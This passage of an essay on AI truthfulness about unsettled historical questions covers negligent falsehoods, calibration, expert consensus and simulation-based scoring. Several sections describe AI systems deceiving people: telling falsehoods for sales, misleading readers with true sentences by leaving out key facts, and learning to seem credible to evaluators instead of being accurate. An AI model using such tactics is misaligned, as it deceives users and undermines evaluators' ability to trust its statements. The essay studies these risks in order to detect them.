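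So Pataut probably can't convince someone who already rejects realism. But for events that a bystander could have watched, realism fits better with how we describe the rest of nature, and anti-realism has a consequence that even Dummett disliked. Realism is less secure for counterfactuals. Dummett pointed out that even the most resolute realist doesn't assume that all of them are definitely true or false.

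Under all of these views, it is wrong to say "Richard did it" when the evidence is evenly balanced, so a speaker can avoid this most obvious mistake without choosing between them.

### Judging a statement without knowing the answer

Much of the current debate about truthfulness in AI began with *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They worried that AI systems would choose statements for their effects. A sales system, for example, might say whatever is most likely to lead to a sale, and a single system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people.

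*Truthful AI* recommends a rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. No system could follow a rule against all falsehoods, because every system makes some errors. To enforce a rule against harmful falsehoods, evaluators would have to trace the effects of each statement, and they would miss people who never realised that a system had deceived them. A rule against dishonesty would require evaluators to know what a system believes, and strong incentives might produce systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods and so pass every test of honesty.

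Under this rule, the standard can rise as systems improve. In 2023, a model that stated as fact that the NIST seeds came from a joke about a pay rise would already have been claiming too much, because it would have been relying on second-hand memories. A model that can look up the 2026 solution has much less excuse for making the same claim.

Truthfulness is also more demanding than sincerity, because a sincere system can be wrong, while a system that said only true things over thousands of conversations would almost certainly believe them.

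Evaluators often won't be able to settle a question themselves. For these cases, *Truthful AI* suggests treating overconfident statements as negligent and allowing any that are hedged enough. Its example of an overconfident statement is "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." A model could instead say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people interpret the evidence differently.

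Evaluators can apply this rule without knowing the answer. Suppose all the evidence about the burned town leaves arson and accident equally likely. One model states that it was arson and another that it was an accident. The evaluator can't tell which is wrong, but she knows that each statement had a 50% chance of being false. If she allows flat statements only when that chance is below 5%, both models fail. The one that happens to be right is still negligent, like a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing. If a model gives flat answers to 100 evenly balanced questions, we should expect about 50 to be false, though we can't tell which.

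This calculation assumes that each answer is either true or false. If there is no fact of the matter, "it was arson" may be untrue without being false. The rule still works if it applies to statements that are unacceptably likely to be *untrue*.

Allowing every unconfident statement is risky because underconfidence can also mislead readers. If a model that usually knows its history says it has no idea whether the town burned, readers will reasonably infer that this is in doubt, even though the charcoal clearly shows that it did. "The evidence is evenly balanced" is also a claim about the evidence, and it can be as negligent as "it was arson". Readers also learn from experience how to interpret a model's phrases. If its "very unsure" answers turn out to be right 80% of the time, they will start to treat "very unsure" as a reason to believe the answer. Evaluators should therefore check for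 too little confidence as well as too much.

### Who decides what is overconfident?

People who disagree about a question often disagree about whether it is open. A committed partisan may think the other side is arguing in bad faith, and so see even a cautious "historians disagree" as a concession to liars. Evaluators can also choose how to read a sentence. "Nobody wanted war in 1914" is false if it means that not one person did, but defensible if it means that few leaders wanted a war on that scale.

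Evaluators can reduce this discretion by deciding in advance how to read words like "nobody", and by penalising "nobody whatsoever" more heavily because it insists on the literal meaning. They can also ask how probable a claim is for people with different but reasonable starting points, instead of whether it is controversial. After the pitch was discovered, the two scholars of the burned town put the probability of arson at 94% and 63%. Both would accept "it was probably arson" and reject "it was certainly arson". This leaves room for argument about which starting points are reasonable, but usually less than there would be about the answer itself.

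A harder problem is that evaluators can't compare a statement about an undecidable question with the truth. They can only judge whether it seems credible, so a system trained to satisfy them will learn to seem credible. Sometimes the easiest way to seem credible is to be accurate, but a system that benefits from misleading people can also use statements that are individually true. For instance, a model could mention that a rival had threatened the town and that excavators found pitch at the gate, but leave out that merchants stored pitch there. Evaluators who checked each sentence would find nothing false, yet many readers would conclude that the fire was arson. If the model had also passed an official test of truthfulness, readers might be even less suspicious.

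*Truthful AI* proposes a partial remedy called truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the earlier answer misleading. If the third party would, a system that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to admit it. But most users won't ask, and a capable system with detailed knowledge of a user may be able to predict when that user will. The method is probably more useful to specialists who test a model before its release, because they can ask thousands of these questions.

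Evans, Cotton-Barratt and their co-authors answered related worries in *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session. One participant feared that standards would pressure AI systems to believe or repeat official falsehoods, and would make people trust the systems more. Evans and his co-authors accepted that this could happen, but put the burden of proof on anyone who would leave a problem unsolved because solving it might make people complacent. They also doubted that people would learn to distrust unregulated systems, since human charlatans often keep devoted followers.

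These replies are reasonable for most everyday questions, where errors tend to come to light, but they are weaker for questions that the evidence cannot settle. If an evaluator wrongly approves a bridge design, the bridge may fall down and reveal the mistake, but nothing will ever reveal the mistake if the evaluator wrongly approves a claim that an unexplained fire was arson. So evaluators of historical answers should concentrate on the parts that someone else can check.

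Governments, companies or political movements might also take control of the evaluators. History is a tempting target because many people are attached to a flattering story about their country and would be angry at a model that contradicted it. *Truthful AI* takes this risk seriously and suggests having several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software or prediction markets.

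A commenter in the online discussion of *Truthful AI* replied that open-source projects and prediction markets deal with questions whose answers become clear fairly quickly. Programmers soon find out whether code works, but a prediction market can't establish what causes inequality between two groups. The causes of the First World War raise the same difficulty. Another contributor answered that the capture of evaluating bodies is a matter of degree, so researchers could measure what share of each body's answers is biased, and that most questions people ask are not political. Users could also choose among competing evaluators. A further comment warned that each major ideology might then end up with its own approved AI.

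A rule against overconfidence is somewhat less dangerous if misused than a list of correct answers, because outsiders can test whether the evaluator applies the rule evenly. They can submit "it was arson" and "it was an accident" in equally confident wording. If the evidence is balanced and the evaluator penalises only one of these claims, it is enforcing an answer.

### Why nobody can measure calibration on these claims

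Measuring calibration requires knowing how often statements turn out to be true. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 historical claims a 70% chance of being true. Later discoveries settle 200 of them, and 140 of those, or 70%, are true. The other 800 could all be false or all be true, so the share of true claims in the whole set could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. We can't narrow that range using the model's answers.

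A model that does well on settled claims may do less well on unsettled ones. Settled claims tend to concern events that left more traces, and perhaps events about which people wrote more, so the model may have had better material to learn from. A good record on settled questions is still some reason to trust a model on similar unsettled ones, but it is a weaker reason when the record is about the dates of battles and the question is about a private motive.

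Anti-realism would make the problem worse. If some of the 800 claims are neither true nor false, there may be no correct percentage to match, even in principle. Researchers have developed ways to score answers without an answer key, but these methods compare answers with one another rather than with what happened.

### What evaluators can still check

Coherence is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a model is told to assume that a fire was either arson or an accident. In separate conversations, it gives arson a probability of 70% and an accident 50%. These add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong. Tetlock and Lebow found a similar error among experts on the Cuban missile crisis.

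We can even show that another pair of probabilities would have been better whatever happened. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Taking 10 points off each of the model's probabilities gives 60% and 40%:

| What really happened | Score for 70% and 50% | Score for 60% and 40% |
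|---|---:|---:|
| Arson | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| Accident | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The second pair does better in both cases, so an evaluator can prefer it without knowing how the fire started. Coherence doesn't guarantee good judgement, though, because a model that gave arson 99% and accident 1% on no evidence would still be coherent.

Evaluators can also check whether an answer is faithful to its sources. They can find out whether a chronicle exists, whether it contains what the model attributes to it, and whether a second chronicler copied the first. They should also look for omissions, since a model could mislead people with true sentences by leaving others out. A faithful answer can still rely on an unreliable source, so a good answer explains how close the source was to the event.

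Researchers may also be able to compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence. They could prompt a model many times to choose between arson and accident. If it picks arson in 95 of 100 attempts but its answers to users express no view, it may be understating its confidence. If it reports 95% confidence but its choice changes from one attempt to the next, it is probably overstating its confidence. Researchers can also look at the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers before it produces one. *Truthful AI* mentions the more ambitious idea of systems transparent enough for some equivalent of a lie detector.

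These comparisons test honesty, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about the fire. It is also unclear when an internal number represents a belief. When GPT-3.5 judged the prenuptial agreement, its 91% mostly reflected the order of the options. A researcher should at least check that the internal confidence stays about the same when the question is reworded before treating it as the model's belief.

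### Taking apart a claim about Constantine

Many questions combine checkable claims with claims that nobody can check. An example is "Constantine converted for political reasons." Constantine was the first Roman emperor to support Christianity, and historians have long argued about his motives. It helps to split the sentence into separate claims and assess each one.

| Part of the claim | Kind | Can anyone check it? |
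|---|---|---|
| Constantine defeated his rival Maxentius near Rome in October 312, and agreed with his co-emperor Licinius in 313 to tolerate Christianity. | Documented fact | Yes |
| Two Christian writers, Lactantius and Eusebius, reported that he had a dream or a vision before the battle. | Documented fact about the reports | Yes, but not what he experienced |
| His coins went on showing the sun god for years, and he was baptised only shortly before he died in 337. | Documented fact | Yes |
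| The coins and the late baptism favour a political motive. | What the evidence favours | Partly, by checking the reasoning and comparing similar cases |
| Jacob Burckhardt portrayed him in 1853 as driven by ambition, while Norman Baynes later defended his sincerity. | What scholars hold | Yes, by reading them |
| Most specialists today think he was sincere. | What scholars hold | Yes, but only with a proper survey |
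| He would not have turned to Christianity without a political advantage. | Residual judgement | No |

A careful answer can make the most progress on claims about what the evidence favours. Constantine's late baptism is weak evidence of insincerity, because many committed Christians of the time delayed baptism in the belief that it washed away earlier sins. A sincere emperor and a calculating one could both have waited, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The coins are also weak evidence, because a sincere Christian who ruled mostly pagan subjects had reasons to keep a familiar design. On the other side, Christians were a minority in 312, particularly in the western provinces that Constantine then ruled. That makes a simple bid for popularity less plausible, though he may have had longer-term political aims. A model that called the late baptism proof of insincerity would be negligent even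 if Constantine was insincere.

The original sentence is also vague in two places. "Converted" could refer to the battle, to his later public support for the Church, or to his baptism. "For political reasons" could mean that politics played some part, that it mattered most, or that he had no religious belief. It is easy to defend the claim that politics played some part, but much harder to defend the claim that he had no belief, because that requires explaining away the reports of Christians who knew him or his court.

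The contrast between political and religious motives may be misleading. Many Romans expected gods to reward their worshippers with victory. If Constantine believed that the Christian god had won him the battle, his religious reason to convert was also a reason to expect success as a ruler. Asking whether politics or religion moved him may be like asking whether bad harvests or a tax caused a revolt when people rebelled over both.

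The remaining question is whether Constantine would have converted without the political advantage. A new document could shift the odds, but even a private letter might have been written for effect, and we can't observe a Constantine who saw nothing to gain from the Church. Realists can say that he had definite motives in 312 that we can't recover. It is less clear that there is a definite truth about what he would have done otherwise, especially if he never separated his religious reasons from his political ones. A model can truthfully report the battle, the coins, the dispute and the weakness of the usual arguments, and then state that the evidence doesn't show whether he would have converted anyway.

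## Is expert consensus the only available stand-in for the truth?

Nobody can check whether Constantine would have converted without a political advantage, so most people would ask what specialists think. Expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among those qualified to judge a question, is the usual substitute when the answer can't be checked. Specialists can read the Greek and Latin sources, know which documents are forgeries, and have heard the objections to most theories. Anyone who ignores them has to redo that work or judge without it.

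Almost everything anyone believes about the past comes from other people. John Locke denied that such borrowed beliefs were knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* quotes his phrase "other men's opinions floating in one's brain". *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, reviews the case for deferring to experts. Elizabeth Anderson and Harry Collins, for example, accept that interests and biases affect scientific disputes, but argue that laypeople have no more reliable option than trusting the consensus. People who reject a consensus often mention Galileo and forget the many dissenters who were wrong.

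Another argument is mathematical and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose 101 historians vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 50% chance, so does the majority, no matter how many people vote.

Experts can't extract more information from the evidence than it contains, so their agreement can't settle a question that the evidence leaves evenly balanced. If a layer of ash is equally likely after arson and after an accident, then so is any opinion that experts form by studying the ash alone, and their agreement favors neither explanation (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). Experts may still know things that an outsider doesn't, such as how most fires in similar towns began, and they are well placed to judge whether the evidence is balanced. Their consensus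 that the ash fits both explanations can therefore be excellent evidence that it does, even though no consensus based on the ash could reveal whether the fire was arson.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

*Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* sets out the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's conditions for trusting agreement among historians. The group must be large, its members must not have been forced to agree, and it must be "uniquely heterogeneous". This means that its members share no nationality, ideology or interest that could explain their agreement, and that no equally varied group agrees on something incompatible. Historians who agree that the Holocaust happened include Jews and Gentiles, Germans and Britons, and people on the left and the right, so a shared bias can't explain their agreement. According to Tucker, those who deny it are all Nazis or Nazi sympathisers, and a shared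 bias explains their agreement well.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller objects that a diverse group can agree for different bad reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. These influences had little to do with one another, but all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

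Miller therefore sets conditions on the evidence as well as on the group. Several different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, and the experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates agreed on a text with phrases such as "women's empowerment", which each government could interpret in its own way. Historians who agree that "nationalism caused the First World War" may likewise each mean something different by it.

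Miller also requires social diversity, because even varied evidence can come from a single biased source. He imagines several kinds of study, all funded by tobacco companies, supporting a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer.

Tucker recognises a consensus only if no expert dissents, which Miller thinks is too strict. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them will is 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 will is 97%. Unanimity can also be a sign that experts are hiding their disagreements. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

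### When a state or a school enforces one version

Soviet historians repeatedly rewrote the history of the Bolshevik revolution as purges changed who could appear in it. Tucker's conditions rule out their agreement as evidence, because a historian who faces prison for denying a claim will affirm it whether it is true or false. The claim may still be true, since Soviet historians also said that the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. An outsider has to look for agreement among people who were free to disagree. Tucker reports that such agreement developed among historians of many nationalities and political views as evidence on the Soviet Union became available.

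Miller's condition about evidence is harder to apply here. A consensus fails it if the experts suppress contrary evidence, but when a government closes an archive, outsiders can't see what it contains, and the published documents may all seem consistent. Miller's diversity condition is more useful, because an outsider can find out whether foreign historians accept the official account.

A school of thought can bias a consensus without anyone being threatened, and its influence can be harder to detect than censorship. Miller cites feminist anthropologists who argue that stereotypes about inventive men and passive women helped to establish "man the hunter", a theory of how human culture developed. Other theories gave women a larger part and fitted the same evidence, but researchers didn't seriously consider them. A group of such researchers could have included many nationalities and political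 opinions, and so appeared to pass Tucker's test, unless someone asked how many were women.

Miller answers that broad diversity also protects against biases nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. Diversity offers less protection against an error that everyone learns during training. Tucker (2009), in *The History of Knowledge of History*, describes how nineteenth-century German historians agreed on beliefs only after they had agreed on methods, which they imported from biblical criticism, classical philology and comparative linguistics. If a method has a flaw, recruiting historians from more countries and teaching them all the same method won't reveal it.

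An outsider can still ask whether scholars who published the opposite view kept their jobs, and whether people who trained elsewhere agree. They can also look for experts who reached a conclusion they had reason to dislike. In the nineteenth century, Tomáš Masaryk helped to expose forged "ancient" poems that Czech nationalists were celebrating. He was a leader of the Czech national movement and later the first president of Czechoslovakia, so bias is a poor explanation of his verdict.

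### Why a hundred experts can count as five

Suppose 100 historians estimate the population of an ancient city, and each is typically wrong by 20,000. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average of the estimates is typically wrong by only 2,000. But if the historians all rely on a census that left out slaves, they will all tend to guess too low, and averaging won't correct that.

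The correlation r measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Let s be the typical error of one expert, so that s² is the variance. The sum of n experts' errors has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of experts adds rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

variance of the average = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

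For independent experts it would be s²/n. A group of n correlated experts is therefore worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.2, their average is only as accurate as that of 100/20.8, or about 5, independent experts. It is typically wrong by about 9,100 people, compared with 2,000 if all 100 experts' errors were independent.

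| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so 900 more experts hardly help when r is 0.2. Close agreement can even be misleading. At a correlation of 0.8, the historians' estimates would typically lie only about 9,000 from their average, but that average would typically be wrong by about 18,000.

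The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and all pairs of experts equally correlated, and it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no questions. Nobody can measure r directly when the right answer is unknown, but an outsider can look for things that would raise it, such as a shared teacher, a shared edition of a text or heavy reliance on one witness.

Discussion makes experts' errors more correlated, but it may also help them correct one another's mistakes. Suppose it halves each historian's typical error from 20,000 to 10,000 and raises the correlation from 0 to 0.2. The typical error of the average of five historians' estimates then falls from 8,900 to 6,000, while that of the average of 100 rises from 2,000 to 4,600. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, reports the philosopher Keith Lehrer's view that equally informed people who respect each other's judgement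 should revise their opinions until they agree. If all historians did so, an outsider could no longer tell from their agreement how many had reached the conclusion independently.

### What happens when many teams get the same data

Experts can disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees. They asked the teams whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams had to decide what to adjust for, such as a player's position or league, and they used 21 different combinations of adjustments.

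One team estimated that the odds of a red card were 11% lower for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned, and another that they were almost three times as high. The median estimate was that they were 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase in the odds for darker-skinned players, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant decrease. The analysts' expertise, their initial beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of the variation.

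Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found sharper disagreement between teams in a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every researcher who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be published. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and called it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common features of the teams and their analyses, along with other factors, but together these left about 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

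Critics doubt that this is a reason to distrust social science in general. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the football data and challenged many readers' pessimistic conclusions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, since immigration may affect support for pensions and support for unemployment benefits differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common research situation, in which people have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair. Some of the disagreement probably came from an ambiguous question, but historians and their readers have to deal with ambiguous questions too.

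Political bias may also have contributed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report that pro-immigration teams tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams found more negative ones. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl trace this result to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, and find no statistically significant effect after correcting it. Borjas and Breznau stand by their result in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). If the result depends on how four teams' data are handled, it is too fragile to show how much politics matters.

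For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, the broadest study so far, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or showed no effect, and 2% showed the opposite effect, but only 34% of the estimates were close to the original in size. Results from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which is closer to the kind of data historians have.

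Historians also have to choose their sources, translate them and decide which ones to trust, so they have more opportunities to diverge than teams who start with the same spreadsheet. They won't necessarily disagree more, because scholars with only one inscription to study will all use it. The greater danger in a field with little evidence is that only one person may have analysed it. If Breznau and colleagues had published only one of their 89 conclusions, chosen at random, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of supporting the hypothesis. Textbooks could then have repeated that conclusion until it looked like a consensus.

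### What an outsider or a model can use instead

People can weigh the arguments themselves instead of counting experts. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes looks for theories that are supported by several kinds of evidence, explain a lot, make successful predictions and survive attempts to refute them. Miller points out that if a minority held the theory that did best on these criteria, Oreskes would have to side with the minority, so the consensus itself adds nothing. Most outsiders can't judge a disputed reading of a damaged papyrus, but they can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that six books all cite the same chronicle. A language model can compare those six books much faster. But it may also accept a bad argument because it is well written, and since it was trained on the work of many of the same authors, its verdict is not independent of theirs.

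An expert's record on similar questions with checkable answers is useful if it is long enough. For example, an archaeologist may have dated hundreds of pots by their style before a laboratory tested them. Short records are much weaker evidence. If 100 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we should expect five or six to get at least eight right. The skill must also be relevant, since someone who is good at dating pots may be poor at judging an emperor's motives. Outsiders and models can use such records where they exist, but few historians have had their judgements scored.

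Predicting later finds is a more demanding test, because nobody can adjust a theory to fit evidence that hasn't turned up yet. In 1879 the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure inferred that the ancestor of most European languages had contained sounds that none of its known descendants preserved. Scholars later deciphered Hittite, an extinct relative of those languages, and in 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz showed that it had a consonant in several of the places where Saussure's theory required one. An outsider can appreciate a success like this without following the linguistics, and a model can search for others, provided the prediction was on record before the find. But when a claim is permanently underdetermined, it and its rivals predict the same finds, so a successful prediction can't decide between them, though it may show that a scholar's general method works.

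Finally, an outsider or a model can report the range of expert opinion instead of its centre. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues mention in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. A reader who sees only a figure in the middle would not know this. This is the easiest of these methods for a model to apply, as long as it has sources that describe the range. The truth may still lie outside the range if the experts share an error. A few cranks can also make the range look wider than it is, so it helps to check whether the people at the extremes share anything besides their conclusion.

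### When experts are divided or few

Tucker (2009) argues in *Historiographic Opinion* that when historians of varied backgrounds are free to disagree and do, the best explanation is that they lack knowledge and are offering opinions. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the majority view as a stand-in for the truth. A vote of 60 to 40 doesn't mean a claim has a 60% chance of being true. If all 100 experts thought the chance was 55%, they would all vote for the claim, and an outsider would see unanimity even though each expert was nearly undecided. It is better to ask experts for their probabilities as well as their verdicts.

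Experts who disagree on one point usually agree on many others. Historians who disagree about responsibility for the First World War agree on who declared war on whom, and when. A good answer can state what both sides accept and then identify exactly where they disagree. That disagreement may involve values as well as facts. Tucker separates historical knowledge sharply from interpretation, but the reviewer of his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds so sharp a separation implausible.

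When there are few experts, even complete agreement may mean little. Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), a blog post about biblical scholarship, quotes Tucker's warning that agreement among only four scientists doesn't imply that they share knowledge. If three of them studied under the fourth, their agreement may amount to little more than one opinion. In that case, their reasoning is more informative than how many of them agree. A single expert with unusual access can also be wrong. For example, the man who made the NIST curve seeds was wrong about their origin. A model should therefore write "the two scholars who have published on this inscription think it is genuine" instead of "scholars agree that it is genuine".

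### Why the most common view in a corpus isn't the experts' view

A language model's training corpus, the text it learns from, is a very poor measure of expert opinion. Suppose 60 specialists study the burned town, and 45 think the fire was an accident while 15 think it was arson. Each writes two articles. A television documentary then attributes the fire to arson, and 1,000 web pages repeat the claim. The corpus now contains 1,120 texts on the fire, and 92% of them attribute it to arson, although only a quarter of the specialists hold that view. The 1,000 pages should count as about one opinion, because their errors are almost perfectly correlated.

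Real corpora have further biases. Tucker observes that there has always been a market for history that makes its readers feel better, by denying their group's guilt or giving it heroic ancestors. Writers serving that market can easily outnumber the specialists. An abandoned theory may also fill more books than the one that replaced it, because people had longer to write about it. How often a view appears also depends heavily on the language it is written in, and a small community's account of its own past may hardly appear at all.

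Hauser and colleagues provide some evidence of the gap between common and expert knowledge. They tested seven models on a databank of 36,000 facts about some 600 past societies, which researchers had compiled from specialist literature. The models had to identify whether a society had some feature, and whether there was direct evidence for this or scholars had only inferred it. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. The specialist questions were also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, and these models are now old. The databank is itself biased, because its compilers relied mainly on scholarship in English.

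Developers train models further after this stage, so a model doesn't always repeat the most common view. But to say what most specialists think, it needs evidence about specialists, such as a survey or a recent review article. Oreskes estimated the consensus on climate change by classifying the abstracts of scientific papers. Other researchers have looked for clusters in citation networks, though critics object that scholars also cite papers they disagree with. A model could judge whether each citation expresses agreement, and do so much faster than people could. If it has neither done this nor found a survey, it can still name scholars who hold each view, without claiming to know which view is more common.

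## Can answers be scored when no outcome will ever arrive?

To score an answer, a developer has to compare it with something, but a question like whether war would have come in 1914 without the assassination will never have an observable outcome. Neither the majority view among experts nor the most common view in a corpus is a safe substitute. Researchers have instead tried comparing answers with simulated histories that they can rerun, evidence that they have hidden, other respondents' answers, and the same respondent's answers to related questions. Each of these comparisons produces a score, but it is harder to work out what a high score is evidence of.

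### Histories that can be rerun

Intelligence analysts often learn from claims about what would have happened, such as "we would have avoided this failure if we had checked our assumptions". IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a programme to find out how people could make such claims more accurately. The programme's page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of these claims before. FOCUS used simulations because nobody can rerun the real world.

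Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Researchers let a computer play the strategy game Civilization V against itself and gave forecasters a long report on one game, in which the Inca became the most powerful empire. The forecasters estimated what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could rerun the altered game many times, so they knew how much difference the river made. Other questions were about a variant of chess, the spread of species in an artificial world, and an epidemic on a fictional island.

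Thirty "superforecasters", who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on world events, answered 100 such questions over a year. Their team's accuracy score was 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A second team, members of the public who followed a step-by-step method, scored 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, and a third team scored about the same as the controls. The superforecasters consulted epidemiologists about the simulated epidemic and then predicted it much better than the epidemiologists did.

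Quartz reported these scores in 2020 and added that no research on the results had yet been published. Later results are hard to find. IARPA says in its summary of the finished programme that hundreds of people took part, but gives no scores. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a conference poster, compared ways of combining the answers of three-person teams. The best one, which averaged in each member's earlier estimates, improved the error score by only 0.0066. FOCUS showed that researchers can score counterfactual judgement, but too little has been published to show which methods improve it.

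In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) applied the idea to language models using Freeciv, a free game of the same type. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the altered game continue. In an expanded version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) reran each saved world about 1,000 times with different random numbers and added a city simulator and a disease simulator.

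The reruns matter because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose we had a perfect simulator of Europe in 1914 and removed the assassination. One historian puts the chance of war at 20% and another at 60%. If war breaks out in 230 of 1,000 runs, the first historian is off by 3 percentage points and the second by 37. The penalty is again the squared distance, so it is 0.0009 for the first historian and 0.137 for the second. If we had watched only one run, we would have had a 23% chance of seeing a war and giving the second historian the better score. The share of runs that end in war is also the kind of conditional chance that Hájek recommends historians talk about. It has a definite value in the simulator, whether or not it had one in the real 1914.

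In the disease simulator, the 24 models had to estimate how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nearly all of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations applied to the same report. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues told the models a true fact about how a game later went and asked for a new forecast. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Some error was unavoidable, because the reruns started from the complete saved game, while the models saw only a written report.

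### Would the skill carry over to 1914?

The superforecasters had earned their title by predicting real events, so their success in FOCUS suggests that the two tasks draw on a common skill. But they could also run 50 games of Civilization before answering, and some of their teammates already played it. Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on the earlier tournaments, told Quartz that he doubted whether their methods would work everywhere.

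Lee and colleagues compared language models' rankings in the simulations with three public rankings of forecasts about real events. The correlations were 0.90, 0.86 and 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement probably reflects general ability, since a more capable model tends to do better at everything. After adjusting for that, the data were compatible with no remaining relationship to any of the three. Nobody yet knows whether training a model in simulated worlds would improve its forecasts of real events.

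These comparisons all use real events that happened. There is no ranking of models by their accuracy on historical counterfactuals, so nobody can check whether results from a game carry over to them. A game also has rules that its programmers wrote down. To simulate July 1914, a programmer would have to decide how German leaders would have reacted to Russia's growing strength, which is what Lebow and Levy disagree about. The simulated Europe would tend to stay at peace if the programmer shared Lebow's view, and to go to war if the programmer shared Levy's. The simulator could still show how much the answer depends on that assumption.

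### Predicting evidence that someone has hidden

Researchers can score a model's answers against real history if they hide part of that history from the model. FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, calls this "pastcasting" when the model is asked about events whose outcome is already known but can read only web pages saved before the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the company's test, which has 1,417 questions and a library of 15 million documents.

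A historian could do something similar with a newly found letter by asking a model what it probably contains before showing it the text. The model would be rewarded for giving a high probability to what the letter turned out to contain. But if the letter is already in print, the model may have read it in training. The unread scrolls from Herculaneum avoid this problem. Researchers could record models' predictions about the scrolls' authors and subjects now, and score them as the scrolls are read.

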